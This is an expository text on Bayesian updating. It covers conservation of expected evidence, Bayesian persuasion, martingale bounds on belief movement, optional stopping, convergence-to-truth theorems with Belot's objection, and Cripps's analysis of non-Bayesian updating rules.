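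The first toss of this coin therefore had an expected information gain of zero about H1 versus H0. Skipping it would still have been a mistake, because it made the second toss informative, with an expected gain of 0.021 bits. An agent who judged each toss separately and refused any with no immediate expected gain would never have tossed the coin.

The gain also depends on the question. The 0.064 bits for the sixth toss cover only which hypothesis is true. On average, the toss will also give her another 0.073 bits about what the chance of heads is if H1 is true. Someone estimating the chance of heads, without caring whether the coin was exactly fair, would learn more from the toss than someone testing for fairness.

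### Conservation of expected evidence

When the partition has only two items, E and not E, the identity makes P(H) a weighted average of P(H | E) and P(H | not E). P(H) therefore lies between them, so if learning E would raise the agent's credence in H, learning that E is false must lower it. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named this rule conservation of expected evidence.

The balance extends to the size of the shifts. As LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an entry on a web forum about rational thinking, explains, a high probability of weak evidence in one direction goes with a low probability of strong evidence in the other. In symbols,

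[P(H | E) − P(H)] × P(E) = [P(H) − P(H | not E)] × P(not E).

On the sixth toss, tails is about a quarter as probable as heads and would move her credence four times as far.

People break the rule when they treat every outcome as support for what they already think. In 1631 the priest Friedrich Spee, who had heard the confessions of condemned witches, described judges who took a prisoner's fear as proof of her guilt and also took its absence as proof, because they believed witches put on a bold front. A judge could consistently hold that fear was a sign of guilt and calm a sign of innocence, or the reverse, or that neither told him anything, but he could not consistently count both against her.

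Some arguments that resemble those of Spee's judges are sound. Suppose a climate theory predicts warmer winters in Europe if the Gulf Stream, an Atlantic current that carries heat north, holds steady, and colder winters if it fails. Either warmer winters with a steady current or colder winters after it failed would support the theory. The rule still applies, but to all four combinations of current and winter, so colder winters with a steady current, or warmer ones after it failed, would have to count against the theory. Unlike in the witch trials, someone could list these unfavorable outcomes in advance.

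By the same rule, absence of evidence is evidence of absence, contrary to the saying, whenever finding the evidence would have counted in favor of the hypothesis, though it may be very weak evidence. Suppose a paleontologist has a credence of 0.5 that a species once lived in a region. If it did, a day's digging has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning up a fossil. If it did not, there are no fossils to find. A day without a fossil lowers her credence to 0.49975. If the ground preserved bones so well that she would have found a fossil with probability 0.9, a day without one would lower her credence to about 0.09.

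An agent therefore cannot design an experiment that she expects to raise her confidence in a favorite theory on average. She can only choose how widely her possible posteriors will spread.

### Choosing the spread

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, call a distribution of posteriors "Bayes plausible" if its average equals the prior. They prove that for every such distribution, some experiment produces it.

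The designer can construct the experiment by running Bayes' theorem backward. Suppose she wants the credence in H to end at q with probability w. She includes a result s that occurs with probability q × w / P(H) if H is true, and with probability (1 − q) × w / (1 − P(H)) if H is false. By Bayes' theorem, an agent who sees s will move to q. She does the same for every other posterior on her list. The probabilities of the results when H is true add up to the average posterior divided by P(H), which is 1 exactly when the average posterior equals the prior. The probabilities when H is false add up to 1 under the same condition. Liang gives the full proof for priors that rule out none of the hypotheses.

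Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both start with a credence of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if her credence reaches 0.5. She always acquits if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of the time if an investigation always reveals the truth.

The prosecutor can do better. He wants her credence to end at 0.5 as often as possible and at 0 the rest of the time. For the average to be 0.3, those posteriors must have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The recipe then calls for an investigation that always reports "guilty" for a guilty defendant (0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1) and reports "guilty" for 3 in 7 innocent ones (0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7). The judge now convicts 60% of the time. Half of the people she convicts are innocent, and she knows this, but each time she sees the report "guilty" her credence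 really is 0.5 and she has no better option than to convict. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and the model assumes that she breaks ties in the prosecutor's favor.)

If a judge's credence in a hypothesis is 0.3, no investigation can have more than a 60% chance of raising it to 0.5 or higher. If the chance were greater, her average credence after the investigation would exceed 0.3, even if her credence fell to 0 in every other case. In general, an agent with credence p in a hypothesis can foresee that her next credence has at most a p/c chance of being c or higher. Someone who gives a theory 10% has at most a 1 in 9 chance of being at least 90% sure of it after the next batch of data, however good the experiment.

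To succeed, the prosecutor must report the outcome whatever it is, and the judge must know how the investigation works. If the prosecutor could withhold unfavorable results, his silence would itself be evidence, and by conservation of expected evidence it would count against guilt. The theorem guarantees only that the right experiment exists as a set of probabilities, so it doesn't help a scientist whose instruments can't produce those probabilities.

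### Whose average it is

The average change is zero only by the agent's own probabilities, and the sixth toss shows how much the answer depends on them.

If H1 is true, the probability of heads on the sixth toss is 6/7, and the expected credence in H1 afterwards is 6/7 × 0.901 + 1/7 × 0.604, or about 0.859. If H0 is true, heads and tails are equally likely, and the expected credence in H1 is about 0.753. The agent does not know which hypothesis is true, so she weights the first average by 16/19 and the second by 3/19. The result is 0.842, her present credence in H1.

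An observer with a different prior will expect the agent's credence to move. Suppose Anne accepts the same two hypotheses and the same beta(6,1) distribution under H1, but puts only 0.5 on H1. She expects the agent's credence to fall from 0.842 to about 0.806, toward her own. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021), in *Information Validates the Prior*, prove a general result of this kind for two people, Anne and Bob, with different priors. Under certain conditions on the experiment, Anne expects more informative data to bring Bob's estimate closer, on average, to her own prior estimate, while Bob expects no change in his estimate on average. Two people who disagree can therefore both want the same experiment, because each expects it to bring the other closer to their own view.

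### Credence in the true hypothesis

The expected credence in a hypothesis after an update, calculated on the assumption that the hypothesis is true, is never lower than the prior. The rise from 0.842 to 0.859 when H1 is true is one example.

To see why, compare the probability of learning Ei if H is true with the agent's own probability of learning it. By Bayes' theorem,

P(Ei | H) = P(Ei) × P(H | Ei) / P(H).

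If H is true, every outcome that would raise her credence in H is more probable than she thinks, and every outcome that would lower it is less probable. Her own probabilities make the average change zero, so if H is true, her credence rises on average. The average rise equals the variance of her possible posteriors, calculated with her own probabilities, divided by her present credence. For the sixth toss, where her credence in H1 is 0.842, this is 0.0141/0.842, or about 0.017. If H1 is false, her credence falls on average by the same variance divided by 1 − 0.842, or about 0.09.

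Under this rule, an agent can still be more likely to move away from the truth than toward it. Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, give the example of Alice, who has a credence of 0.1 that a die is loaded. A loaded die would show a five with probability 1/5 and each other face with probability 4/25. If she throws a five, her credence rises to about 0.118, and if she throws anything else, it falls to about 0.096. If the die is loaded, her credence has an 80% chance of falling, but its average after the throw is 0.1006, slightly above her prior.

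They also prove something stronger, that the average logarithm of her credence in the truth cannot fall. The logarithm penalizes large falls heavily, so the average can't hold up only because a few big gains offset many serious losses. Francetich and Kreps asked many colleagues in economics and statistics whether they knew the result. None had seen it before or was surprised by it, and the more ardent Bayesians complained that it was unnatural to state. Their complaint has some basis, since each average assumes that a particular hypothesis is true, and an agent who is unsure which one is true can't tell which average applies to her.

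The logarithmic result is much older. The statistician I. J. Good included a version of it in *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors* in 1965 and credited it to Alan Turing, his wartime codebreaking colleague. In Good's version, the expected logarithm of the Bayes factor in favor of the truth is positive.

The logarithm matters here because the plain average of a Bayes factor can mislead. In an appendix on bell-shaped data, Metodiev and colleagues calculate that when the alternative hypothesis is true, the expected Bayes factor for the null hypothesis is 1. They take this to mean that a Bayesian then expects no evidence for or against the null. The sixth toss suggests otherwise. If the coin is fair, the Bayes factor for H1 will be 12/7 or 2/7 with equal probability, which also averages to 1. But the factor of 12/7 would raise her credence in H1 by only 0.059, while the factor of 2/7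 would lower it by 0.238, so on average her credence in H1, the false hypothesis, would fall by about 0.09.

*Posterior Probabilities* (Hart and Rinott, 2022) extends the result from the average posterior to the whole distribution of posteriors. For any threshold, the agent's probability that her credence in H will end above it is at least as high conditional on H as it is unconditionally.

An agent's expected credence in a true hypothesis can fall if the hypothesis is broad. H1 allows every chance of heads from 0 to 1, and the figure of 0.859 assumes that the coin's chance follows the agent's beta(6,1) distribution, which favors high values. If the chance is really 0.6, H1 is true, since the coin is not fair, but her expected credence in H1 after the sixth toss is only 0.782, down from 0.842. Her expected credence rises only if the chance of heads is above 0.801, her probability for heads.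 The rule holds for H1 only on average over the chances it allows, some of which are closer to a fair coin's than to what she has come to expect.

A false hypothesis can also gain credence on average when there are three hypotheses. This can't happen with only two, because the true one's gain is the false one's loss. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.6, the agent gives each a credence of 1/3, and the truth is 0.6. After one toss, her expected credence is 0.389 in 0.6, 0.361 in 0.5, and 0.25 in 0.1. The false hypothesis of 0.5 gains because it is close to the true one, and both gain credence that 0.1 loses.

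Hart and Rinott show that, for one toss, the expected credence in a false value falls exactly when the agent's average estimate of the chance lies between the false value and the true one. Here her estimate is 0.4, which is below both 0.5 and 0.6. If she had started with more credence in 0.6 and less in 0.1, so that her estimate was 0.55, the same toss would have lowered her expected credence in 0.5.

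## How beliefs move over many updates

The expected change in an agent's credence is zero over any number of updates. Suppose she will see two batches of data. After the first she will hold some credence p1, and by the one-step argument she will then expect her next credence, p2, to equal p1 on average. Her present expectation of p2 is therefore the average of the possible values of p1, weighted by their probabilities. By the one-step argument again, that average is her present credence, p0. Repeating this reasoning extends the result to further batches.

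An agent starts with credence 0.5 that the coin is biased 0.8 toward heads and credence 0.5 that it is fair. After two tosses, her credence in "biased" will be 0.719 with probability 0.445 (two heads), 0.390 with probability 0.41 (one of each) or 0.138 with probability 0.145 (two tails). The average of these credences, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.5, the same as her starting credence.

Each expectation in this chain depends on what the agent knows at the time. Mathematicians call this growing record a filtration, in which the information available after t batches includes everything available after t − 1. A credence can be a martingale relative to one record but not another. For example, a friend who has already seen the next toss can foresee exactly how the agent's credence will move. As with a single update, the expectations are calculated with the agent's own probabilities. *One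 Probability, Two Roles* (Lu, 2026) separates the probabilities a forecaster uses from those that govern what actually happens. A forecaster's errors average out in the world only if her forecasts are correct on average, given what she knew when she made them.

### Movement and uncertainty

How much a Bayesian's credence moves before she learns the answer to a question depends on luck and on how the evidence arrives, but the expected movement does not. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, measure her uncertainty about a hypothesis by p(1 − p), where p is her credence. This is 1/4 at an even split and 0 at certainty. They measure movement by the sum of the squared changes in p, and prove that expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

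The proof looks at a single update from p to p'. Multiplying out the terms gives

(p' − p)^2 − [p(1 − p) − p'(1 − p')] = (2p − 1)(p − p').

The left side is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty. On the right, she already knows 2p − 1, and the expected value of p − p' is zero, so the whole right side has an expected value of zero. Adding up the updates gives the result for any period. If she is sure to learn the truth eventually, her uncertainty ends at 0, so her total expected movement is p(1 − p) at her starting credence.

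Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and has a credence in "both will be heads".

| Tosses | Credence in two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1/4, 1/2, 1 | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 1/4, 1/2, 0 | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 1/4, 0, 0 | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 1/4, 0, 0 | 1/16 |

The four paths are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which is 1/4 × 3/4. The average would be the same if she learned the answer all at once. Her credence would then jump to 1 with probability 1/4, a movement of 9/16, or drop to 0 with probability 3/4, a movement of 1/16.

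The changes are squared because the total distance a credence moves depends on the size of its steps. Suppose a credence starts at 1/2 and goes up or down by 0.01 with equal probability until it reaches 0 or 1. This takes 2,500 steps on average, for an average total distance of 25. With steps of 0.001, it takes 250,000 steps on average, for a distance of 250. The expected sum of squared changes is 1/4 in both cases. A limit on total distance therefore couldn't separate a Bayesian who receives her evidence in tiny pieces from someone who keeps dithering.

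Because movement can't be negative and has a known average, very large values must be rare. For a credence that starts at 1/2 and ends in certainty, a movement above 5 can have at most a 5% chance, since a higher chance would push the average above 1/4. Augenblick and Rabin lower this cutoff to 2.69 by also bounding the variance of movement, and then to 2.065 with a longer proof. Their numerical calculations suggest that the true cutoff is about 1.31. A credence that goes from 0.5 to 0.9, 0.3, 0.9, 0.3 and finally 1 has a movement of 1.73, which is suspicious under the numerical cutoff but not under the proved one.

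These cutoffs assume that the starting credence was right, meaning that the event really had that chance given what the agent knew. Too much movement is therefore evidence of bad updating or a bad prior, but doesn't by itself show which.

There is no comparable cutoff for too little movement in a single sequence. Suppose a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe, and the chance of a gaffe is the same on each of the 100 days before the election. If his chance of winning starts at 1/2, then half the time there is no gaffe, and an observer's credence rises slowly to 1 with a total movement of only about 0.003. Otherwise it rises until the gaffe and then drops to 0, and these large drops bring the average movement to 1/4. Many sequences together are more informative. For 200 independent questions that start at 1/2 and reach an answer, Augenblick and Rabin show that the total movement across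 all the questions has at least a 95% chance of falling between 14.6 and 85.4, around a mean of 50.

The theorem also misses some violations of the martingale property. When p is exactly 1/2, the factor 2p − 1 is zero, so movement equals the fall in uncertainty however she updates. This holds even for someone who always jumps from 1/2 to 3/4, which violates the martingale property. Excess movement is evidence only of a tendency to drift back toward 1/2.

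For an estimate of a quantity, the analogous result replaces p(1 − p) with the variance of the agent's belief. The analyst with a beta(2,2) prior for a coin's chance of heads expects two tosses to lower her variance from 0.05 to 0.033. Her estimate will move by 1/6 with probability 0.6, so its expected squared change is 0.017, which equals the expected drop in variance. An outsider who sees only her estimates can't apply this check, because he doesn't know how uncertain she was. An inflation forecast that swings from 1% to 9% and back might reflect confusion, or it might come from someone who thought anything from −50% to 50% was possible.

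### The chance of ever reaching a given credence

An agent with credence p in a hypothesis assigns a probability of at most p/q to her credence ever reaching q. This extends the earlier bound, which covered only her next credence, to every credence she will hold, however many batches she sees.

To prove it, suppose she freezes her credence the first time it reaches q and ignores all later data. Its expected change from each batch is zero, whether or not she has frozen it, so after n batches its average is still p. Her credence is at least q in the cases where she froze it and at least zero in the rest, so q times the probability of having reached q within n batches is at most p. This holds for every n, so it also holds without a time limit. The general result is called Ville's inequality, after Jean Ville, who published it in 1939.

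Someone who is 30% sure of a hypothesis has at most a 50% chance of ever becoming 60% sure. The actual chance is close to this maximum if the evidence comes in very small steps and eventually settles the question. Under those conditions, someone who starts 50% sure has about a 5/9 chance of becoming 90% sure at some point, and in a tenth of those cases the hypothesis will be false.

If the hypothesis H is false, the total Bayes factor in its favor has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k. This follows from the freezing argument, because the Bayes factor for a false hypothesis averages 1, as the sixth toss of the coin showed. The bound requires the rival hypothesis to fix the probabilities of the data exactly, as "the coin is fair" does. Raising the probability of H from 0.5 to 0.9 takes a Bayes factor of 9, so a false hypothesis that starts at 0.5 has at most a 1 in 9 chance of ever reaching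 0.9.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Researchers often check their results partway through and stop if they like what they see, a practice statisticians call optional stopping. It invalidates ordinary significance tests at a fixed level. A researcher who tests a true null hypothesis after every observation is certain to get a result significant at the 5% level if she continues long enough. If she instead waits for a Bayes factor of 20 against the hypothesis that a coin is fair, and the coin is fair, she has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever seeing one.

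A Bayesian can't design an experiment that is certain to lower her credence in a hypothesis, because her possible posteriors average to her prior. *When several Bayesians agree that there will be no reasoning to a foregone conclusion* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1996) extends this result to an onlooker who accepts the same statistical model but has a different prior. Suppose an investigator starts with a credence of 0.5 and plans to stop when it reaches 0.9, while the onlooker's credence is only 0.1. If the hypothesis is false, the investigator has at most a 1/9 chance of reaching 0.9. So even if he were sure to reach it when the hypothesis is true, the onlooker would put the investigator's chance of success at no more than 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9, or 0.2.

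The protection depends on countable additivity, an axiom on which the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is the sum of their separate probabilities. Suppose an agent thinks a whole number is equally likely to come from either of two sources. Source A gives 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. Source B is equally likely to give any number, so each has probability zero, although B is sure to give one of them. Countable additivity rules out this belief about B, because infinitely many zeros add up to 0, not 1. An agent who rejects the axiom can hold the belief, but whatever number she sees will have had probability zero under B and a positive probability under A, so she will become certain that it came from A. She therefore knows before looking that her credence in A will go from 1/2 to 1.

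For an agent who keeps the axiom, the stopping rule does not affect the Bayes factor. Whether she stops depends only on the record so far, so given that record, stopping is equally probable under every hypothesis and its probability cancels. In 1957 Lindley considered an experimenter who keeps sampling until the Bayes factor reaches a chosen level, and wrote that "the fact that he did so is irrelevant to a Bayesian". Rouder (2014), who quotes him, recommended that psychologists consider optional stopping in practice.

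Rouder supported this by simulating 20,000 experiments under each hypothesis and calculating the posterior odds for each experiment. Under the null hypothesis, the data came from a bell curve with mean 0. Under the alternative, the mean was itself drawn at random from a bell curve around 0. Among experiments with posterior odds of 3.5 to 1 for the null, about 3.5 times as many came from the null as from the alternative, as they should have. The odds matched the actual proportions just as well when each experiment continued until the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or it had 25 observations.

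Sanborn, Hills and colleagues (2014) accepted that a Bayes factor keeps its meaning under any stopping rule, but replied that the rule still influences which data people collect. Both claims are true. A researcher who stops once the odds reach 10 to 1 will report strong evidence more often than one who always takes ten observations. Some of those reports will be wrong, but by her own probabilities she should expect no more errors among them than the odds imply.

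De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, object to the phrase "by her own probabilities". Rouder drew the true effects from the same prior that he used in the analysis. De Heide and Grünwald ran a similar test on a fertilizer experiment, using a standard prior for the size of the effect, but they fixed the true average height of the wheat at 1 meter with the old fertilizer and 1.3 meters with the new one. The calculated odds were only slightly off when each experiment had ten observations. They were badly off with optional stopping, and experiments that stopped early showed much stronger evidence than the true frequencies justified.

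This doesn't contradict Rouder's result, which holds on average over the prior. Similarly, in the earlier example of a coin with a 0.6 chance of heads, the agent's expected credence in the true hypothesis that the coin was not fair went down. De Heide and Grünwald's main objection is that hardly anyone believes the priors in use. If corn grows to 2 meters with the old fertilizer, the standard prior, with its usual spread measured in meters, gives more than a 1 in 20 chance that a new fertilizer will add at least 6 meters. For a coin of unknown bias, a popular prior makes a chance of heads within 0.01 of 0 or 1 about ten times as probable as one within 0.01 of 1/2. De Heide and Grünwald offered Bayesians who use this prior a bet that was favorable under it, and most declined.

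Some default priors create a further problem because they depend on the design of the experiment. If a researcher plans 40 pots of wheat and looks at the results after 23, it is unclear whether she should use the prior for 40 pots or for 23, and the two give different answers. Rouder's check can't be run until she chooses one. Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, add that authors who say Bayesian methods "handle" optional stopping often mean different things. One may mean that the posterior doesn't depend on the stopping rule, another that the odds match frequencies on average over the prior, and another that false positives stay rare.

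The dispute is therefore mostly about priors. An agent who would bet according to her prior can stop collecting data whenever she likes, but a researcher who took her prior from a software package has a weaker guarantee. She would be wise to check how her conclusions change under fixed, plausible effects before she uses a stopping rule that depends on the data.

### Why beliefs settle down

The p/q bound also shows that a Bayesian expects to stop changing her mind. Suppose her credence is 0.4 or lower. Her chance of ever reaching 0.6 is at most 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. Once there, her credence in the opposite hypothesis is 0.4 or lower, so her chance of ever returning to 0.4 is also at most 2/3. The probability of ten such swings is at most (2/3)^10, about 1.7%, and the probability of infinitely many is zero. The same argument works for any two levels, however close together, so with probability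 1 her credence converges. This is a case of Doob's martingale convergence theorem, which covers any martingale that stays within fixed bounds.

An agent's credences can converge without converging to the truth. In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) describes someone who hears the results of endless tosses of a coin and wants to know whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. Her credences converge, but only because they never change, since the tosses are no evidence about the coin's denomination.

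If the complete, infinite record of observations would settle whether a hypothesis is true, the agent must give probability 1 to her credence going to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false. Paul Lévy published this theorem in 1937. Doob proved a version for unknown quantities such as a coin's chance of heads. The long-run frequency of heads reveals that chance, so she gives probability 1 to her posterior concentrating around the true value. The theorem requires countable additivity and an agent who conditions on everything she observes.

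Doob's theorem allows an agent to fail to learn the truth so long as her prior gives such failures a total probability of zero, and this can cover many cases. Someone who is certain that a coin's chance of heads is 1/3 satisfies the theorem, although she will never learn the truth about a coin with any other chance of heads. Belot reports a 1963 result by the statistician David Freedman that, for processes with finitely many possible outcomes, the agent will learn the true chances if and only if her prior gives some probability to every neighborhood, however small, of those chances. With infinitely many possible outcomes, this condition is not enough. Freedman showed that for any two hypotheses about the chances, there is a prior that gives some probability to every neighborhood of the true one and still leads the agent, almost surely, to the false one.

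In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a condition under which one agent can be certain of coming to agree with another who sees the same data. Suppose that any event Bob gives probability zero also has probability zero for Ann. Then Ann must be certain that her forecasts and Bob's will merge, meaning that as the data accumulate, the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event, even one that depends on the entire future, shrinks to zero.

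The condition can hold for one person and not the other. Suppose Ann thinks every chance of heads equally likely, while Bob puts half his credence on the coin being exactly fair and spreads the rest as Ann does. Ann is certain that their beliefs will merge, because Bob rules out nothing that she thinks possible. Bob is not certain, because Ann gives probability zero to the coin being exactly fair. If it is fair, their forecasts for the next toss will converge on 1/2, but Bob will become almost sure that the frequency of heads will settle at exactly 1/2, while Ann will always give that probability zero.

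Merging can also take a long time. When two people agree on the likelihoods of two hypotheses, each new observation multiplies both their odds by the same factor, so the ratio between their odds never changes. If one starts at even odds and the other at 1 to 999, then after evidence with a Bayes factor of 1,000 their credences are 0.999 and 0.50. A Bayes factor of a million would bring them to 0.999999 and 0.999.

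### Belot's objection

Many Bayesians find these theorems reassuring because they seem to show that the choice of prior matters little in the long run. Belot considers them a liability because they imply that an agent must be certain of her own eventual success, even on problems where failure is common. He calls this certainty orgulity, an old word for pride.

Belot's main example is an agent who sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and wants to know whether the whole sequence has a property such as eventually repeating forever. No finite stretch can settle this, because any stretch could continue either way. Belot calls a prior open-minded if, whatever the agent has seen so far, some further digits would bring her credence in the property to at least 1/2 and others would bring it below 1/2.

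For any open-minded agent, there is some sequence of observations that keeps her credence from settling on the truth. Suppose she wants to know whether a sequence of binary digits will eventually be all 0s. She gives credence 1/2 to a fair coin producing every digit, and 1/2 to a process that tosses the coin n times and then writes 0 forever, where n is 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4 and so on. If the tenth digit is a 1, her credence in "eventually all 0s" drops to about 0.001. After eleven 0s in a row, it is back up to 0.57. Another 1 makes it drop again, and 23 more 0s bring it back up. If the runs of 0s keep lengthening this way, she will never stop changing her mind.

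She gives such sequences a total probability of zero. When her credence is 0.001, the p/q bound limits her probability of ever getting back to 0.57 to less than 1 in 500, and each later recovery is less probable still. But the defeating sequences are topologically typical. This means that if two players take turns adding a finite block of digits of any length, the second player can make the resulting sequence defeat her whatever the first player does.

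Belot objects that a Bayesian can't admit even a small chance of failing. He doesn't object to the failure itself, since any open-minded method, Bayesian or not, fails on typical sequences here. He also argues that she can't dismiss the troublesome sequences as far-fetched skeptical scenarios, like the possibility that the world is an illusion, because observation would eventually rule out any such sequence if it were false.

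A second reply is to forbid open-minded priors for such questions. Belot answers with the example of a forecaster who announces the probability of snow every day. If it snows exactly on the days when her forecast is below 1/2, her forecasts will be badly wrong forever. Every Bayesian forecaster, open-minded or not, is certain that her forecasts won't go wrong in the long run, but they do on topologically typical sequences.

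Belot's argument is weakest where it relies on topological typicality. Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Pride and Probability*, notes that the sequences in which the frequency of 1s settles at exactly 1/2 are topologically negligible, because the second player can keep adding blocks long enough to move the frequency away from 1/2. Anyone who used the topological standard to predict what will happen would have to expect the frequency of heads from a fair coin never to settle down. But the argument can survive without that standard. Nielsen and Stewart (2019) read Belot as claiming only that some doubt about eventual success is permissible. On that reading, he needs only a reasonable person who has such a doubt, since the theorems don't allow that doubt.

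Simon Huttegger, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015), argues that most of the worry goes away if convergence concerns an arbitrarily large but finite number of observations. The agent in the example is modest by this measure. After the eleven 0s, she has a credence of 0.57 that the 0s will continue forever and 0.43 that they will end. She is not certain of the answer at any finite stage, only about a limit that nobody will observe.

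The objection also depends on the question the agent asks. Zaffora Blando shows that success is topologically typical for several natural classes of problems in which finite evidence nearly always determines the answer. "Will a 1 ever appear?" is an easy case, because a single 1 settles it. But she also finds that every sufficiently complex class contains problems on which failure is typical.

Adam Elga, in *Bayesian Humility* (2016), accepts that an agent may reasonably doubt her eventual success, and gives up countable additivity instead. The convergence theorems need this axiom, so an agent without it can give a positive probability to never finding the truth. Nielsen and Stewart extend his argument, but *Deceptive Credences* (2021) replies that the resulting credences are hardly modest, because they give a positive probability to the agent being deceived by her own updating. In the example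 of the two sources of whole numbers, the agent would become certain that the number came from A even if it came from B, which she gave a probability of 1/2 before she looked. Without countable additivity, she has no guarantee against such foregone conclusions.

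## Other updating rules and what they give up

Conditioning is divisible, and an agent who uses it expects no change in her credence on average. Both properties follow from the definition of conditional probability, but some other updating rules have only one of them.

### Moving part of the way

The economists Epstein, Noor and Sandroni proposed a model in 2010 for people who react too little or too much to news. Their agent works out the Bayesian posterior but moves from her present credence p by only a fraction λ of the distance:

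new credence = (1 − λ) × p + λ × (Bayesian posterior).

With λ = 1, this is conditioning. A smaller λ makes her cautious, and a larger one makes her overreact. Her expected change in belief is zero for any λ, because the possible Bayesian posteriors average to p, and so does any fixed mixture of them with p.

*Divisible Updating* (Cripps 2018) uses a bus stop example to show that the rule is not divisible. A passenger starts with a credence of 1/2 that the bus service is good rather than bad. Suppose that λ is 1/2 and that a period with no bus is half as probable under a good service as under a bad one. Two periods pass without a bus. If she arrives at the end and updates on both periods at once, the Bayesian posterior is 1/5, and she moves halfway to it, to 0.350. If she waits at the stop and updates after each period, she first moves to 0.417, halfway to the Bayesian posterior of 1/3. After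 the second period, the Bayesian posterior is 0.263, and she again moves halfway, to 0.340.

Dividing the wait into shorter periods lowers the figure further. In a later version of the paper, Cripps (2019) shows that this rule becomes divisible when updating is continuous, which here would take her to 1/3. He also proves that any rule with zero expected change is equivalent to Bayesian updating with the wrong likelihoods. Suppose the true probability of a period with no bus is 0.4 under a good service and 0.8 under a bad one. When the passenger's credence is 1/2, she updates as a Bayesian would if she thought these probabilities were 0.5 and 0.7. Once her credence has fallen to 0.417, she updates as if they were 0.517 and 0.717. Because her misreading shifts with her credence, updating on two periods one at a time gives a different result from updating on both at once.

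Her expected change is also zero for only one update at a time. By her starting probabilities, an empty first period would be followed by another empty one with probability 2/3. Her credence would then go from 0.417 to 0.340, or to 0.549 if a bus came, for an average of 0.410. She can therefore foresee that after a first fall, her credence will on average fall again. But once she reaches 0.417, she gives another empty period a probability of only 0.633 and expects no change. The earlier argument that expected change is zero over any number of updates doesn't apply to her because it assumes conditioning at each step.

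With λ above 1, the rule can produce impossible credences. At λ = 1.5, updating on three empty periods at once would give her a credence of −0.08. When the credences stay valid, an overreacting agent who understands her own rule can choose how to group her evidence. Cripps finds that she would learn fastest from the empty periods by updating continuously while her credence is high, then ignoring the evidence for a while and updating on the rest all at once.

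An agent who moves only halfway to the Bayesian posterior at each step can be moved even by uninformative evidence. Suppose a signal is "minus" with probability 0.1 and "plus" with probability 0.4 if H is true, and the other way round if H is false. The pair "minus, plus" is then equally probable whether or not H is true. But an agent who starts at 1/2 goes to 0.35 and then to 0.516, while the pair in reverse order leaves her at 0.484. Cripps offers this kind of case as a reason to want divisibility, which means that a rule gives the same answer however the evidence is split. Without it, an agent who thinks that uninformative evidence should not move her cannot be sure of obeying that principle.

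### Shadow priors

Cripps then works out which rules satisfy divisibility and three other axioms. Evidence that is equally probable under every hypothesis must leave the agent's credences unchanged. The update must depend on the signals' probabilities, not their names. And for any set of credences short of certainty, some evidence must lead her to it, with different evidence leading to different credences.

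He proves that a rule satisfies all four axioms if and only if it works in three steps. The agent converts her credences into a "shadow prior" using some fixed one-to-one map, updates the shadow prior by Bayes' theorem with the correct likelihoods, and then reverses the map to get her new credences. In conditioning, the map leaves her credences unchanged.

Such rules are divisible because the agent's conversion back after one batch cancels her conversion for the next. A long series of updates is therefore a single Bayesian calculation with one conversion at each end. It is harder to show that no other rule is divisible. Cripps rewrites credences as logarithms of odds, which turns divisibility into an equation that the mathematicians Aczél and Hosszú had solved in 1956.

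Suppose the map squares the odds. After one empty period, the passenger has odds of 0.707, a credence of 0.414. To update on a second empty period, she squares the odds to get 0.5, multiplies by the Bayes factor of 1/2 to get 0.25, and takes the square root. Her new odds are 0.5, a credence of 1/3. If she instead updates on both periods at once from even odds, she multiplies 1 by 1/4 and takes the square root, which also gives 0.5.

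This amounts to replacing each Bayes factor with its square root. Like the halfway rule, it is a compromise between the prior and the Bayesian posterior, but it takes the geometric mean of the odds instead of the ordinary average of the credences. The opposite map, which takes the square root of the odds, squares every Bayes factor, so its user counts all her evidence twice. Cripps shows that raising likelihoods to a fixed power is the only way to rescale them that satisfies his axioms.

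The table compares these rules in the bus stop example. The middle columns start from a credence of 0.5 that the service is good. The last column gives the credence that someone whose credence is now 0.9 expects to have after one more period.

| Rule | Two empty periods, one at a time | Both at once | Expected credence, from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 0.333, then 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.900 |
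| Halfway to the posterior | 0.417, then 0.340 | 0.350 | 0.900 |
| Square root of the Bayes factor | 0.414, then 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.906 |
| Square of the Bayes factor | 0.200, then 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.858 |
| Evidence reversed | 0.667, then 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.837 |
| Never updating | 0.500, then 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.900 |

Someone who counts evidence twice and is 90% sure that the service is good can foresee that the next period will, on average, make her less sure. Dividing the same evidence into different batches and comparing the results would not reveal her mistake, because she counts every observation twice.

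Cripps gives the "evidence reversed" rule as an example of how much the axioms allow. Its map swaps the credences in the two hypotheses, so the passenger takes every empty period as a sign of a good service. Her updating is still divisible, but with enough evidence she will become certain of the wrong answer.

Most rules in this class do better, because the shadow credences are those of a Bayesian and so converge on the truth. Cripps shows that the agent's actual credences also converge on the truth if it is among her hypotheses, the data can distinguish the hypotheses, small changes in the evidence have small effects, and she accepts conclusive evidence as conclusive. Someone who counts all her evidence twice will therefore learn the truth eventually, but she will be badly overconfident along the way.

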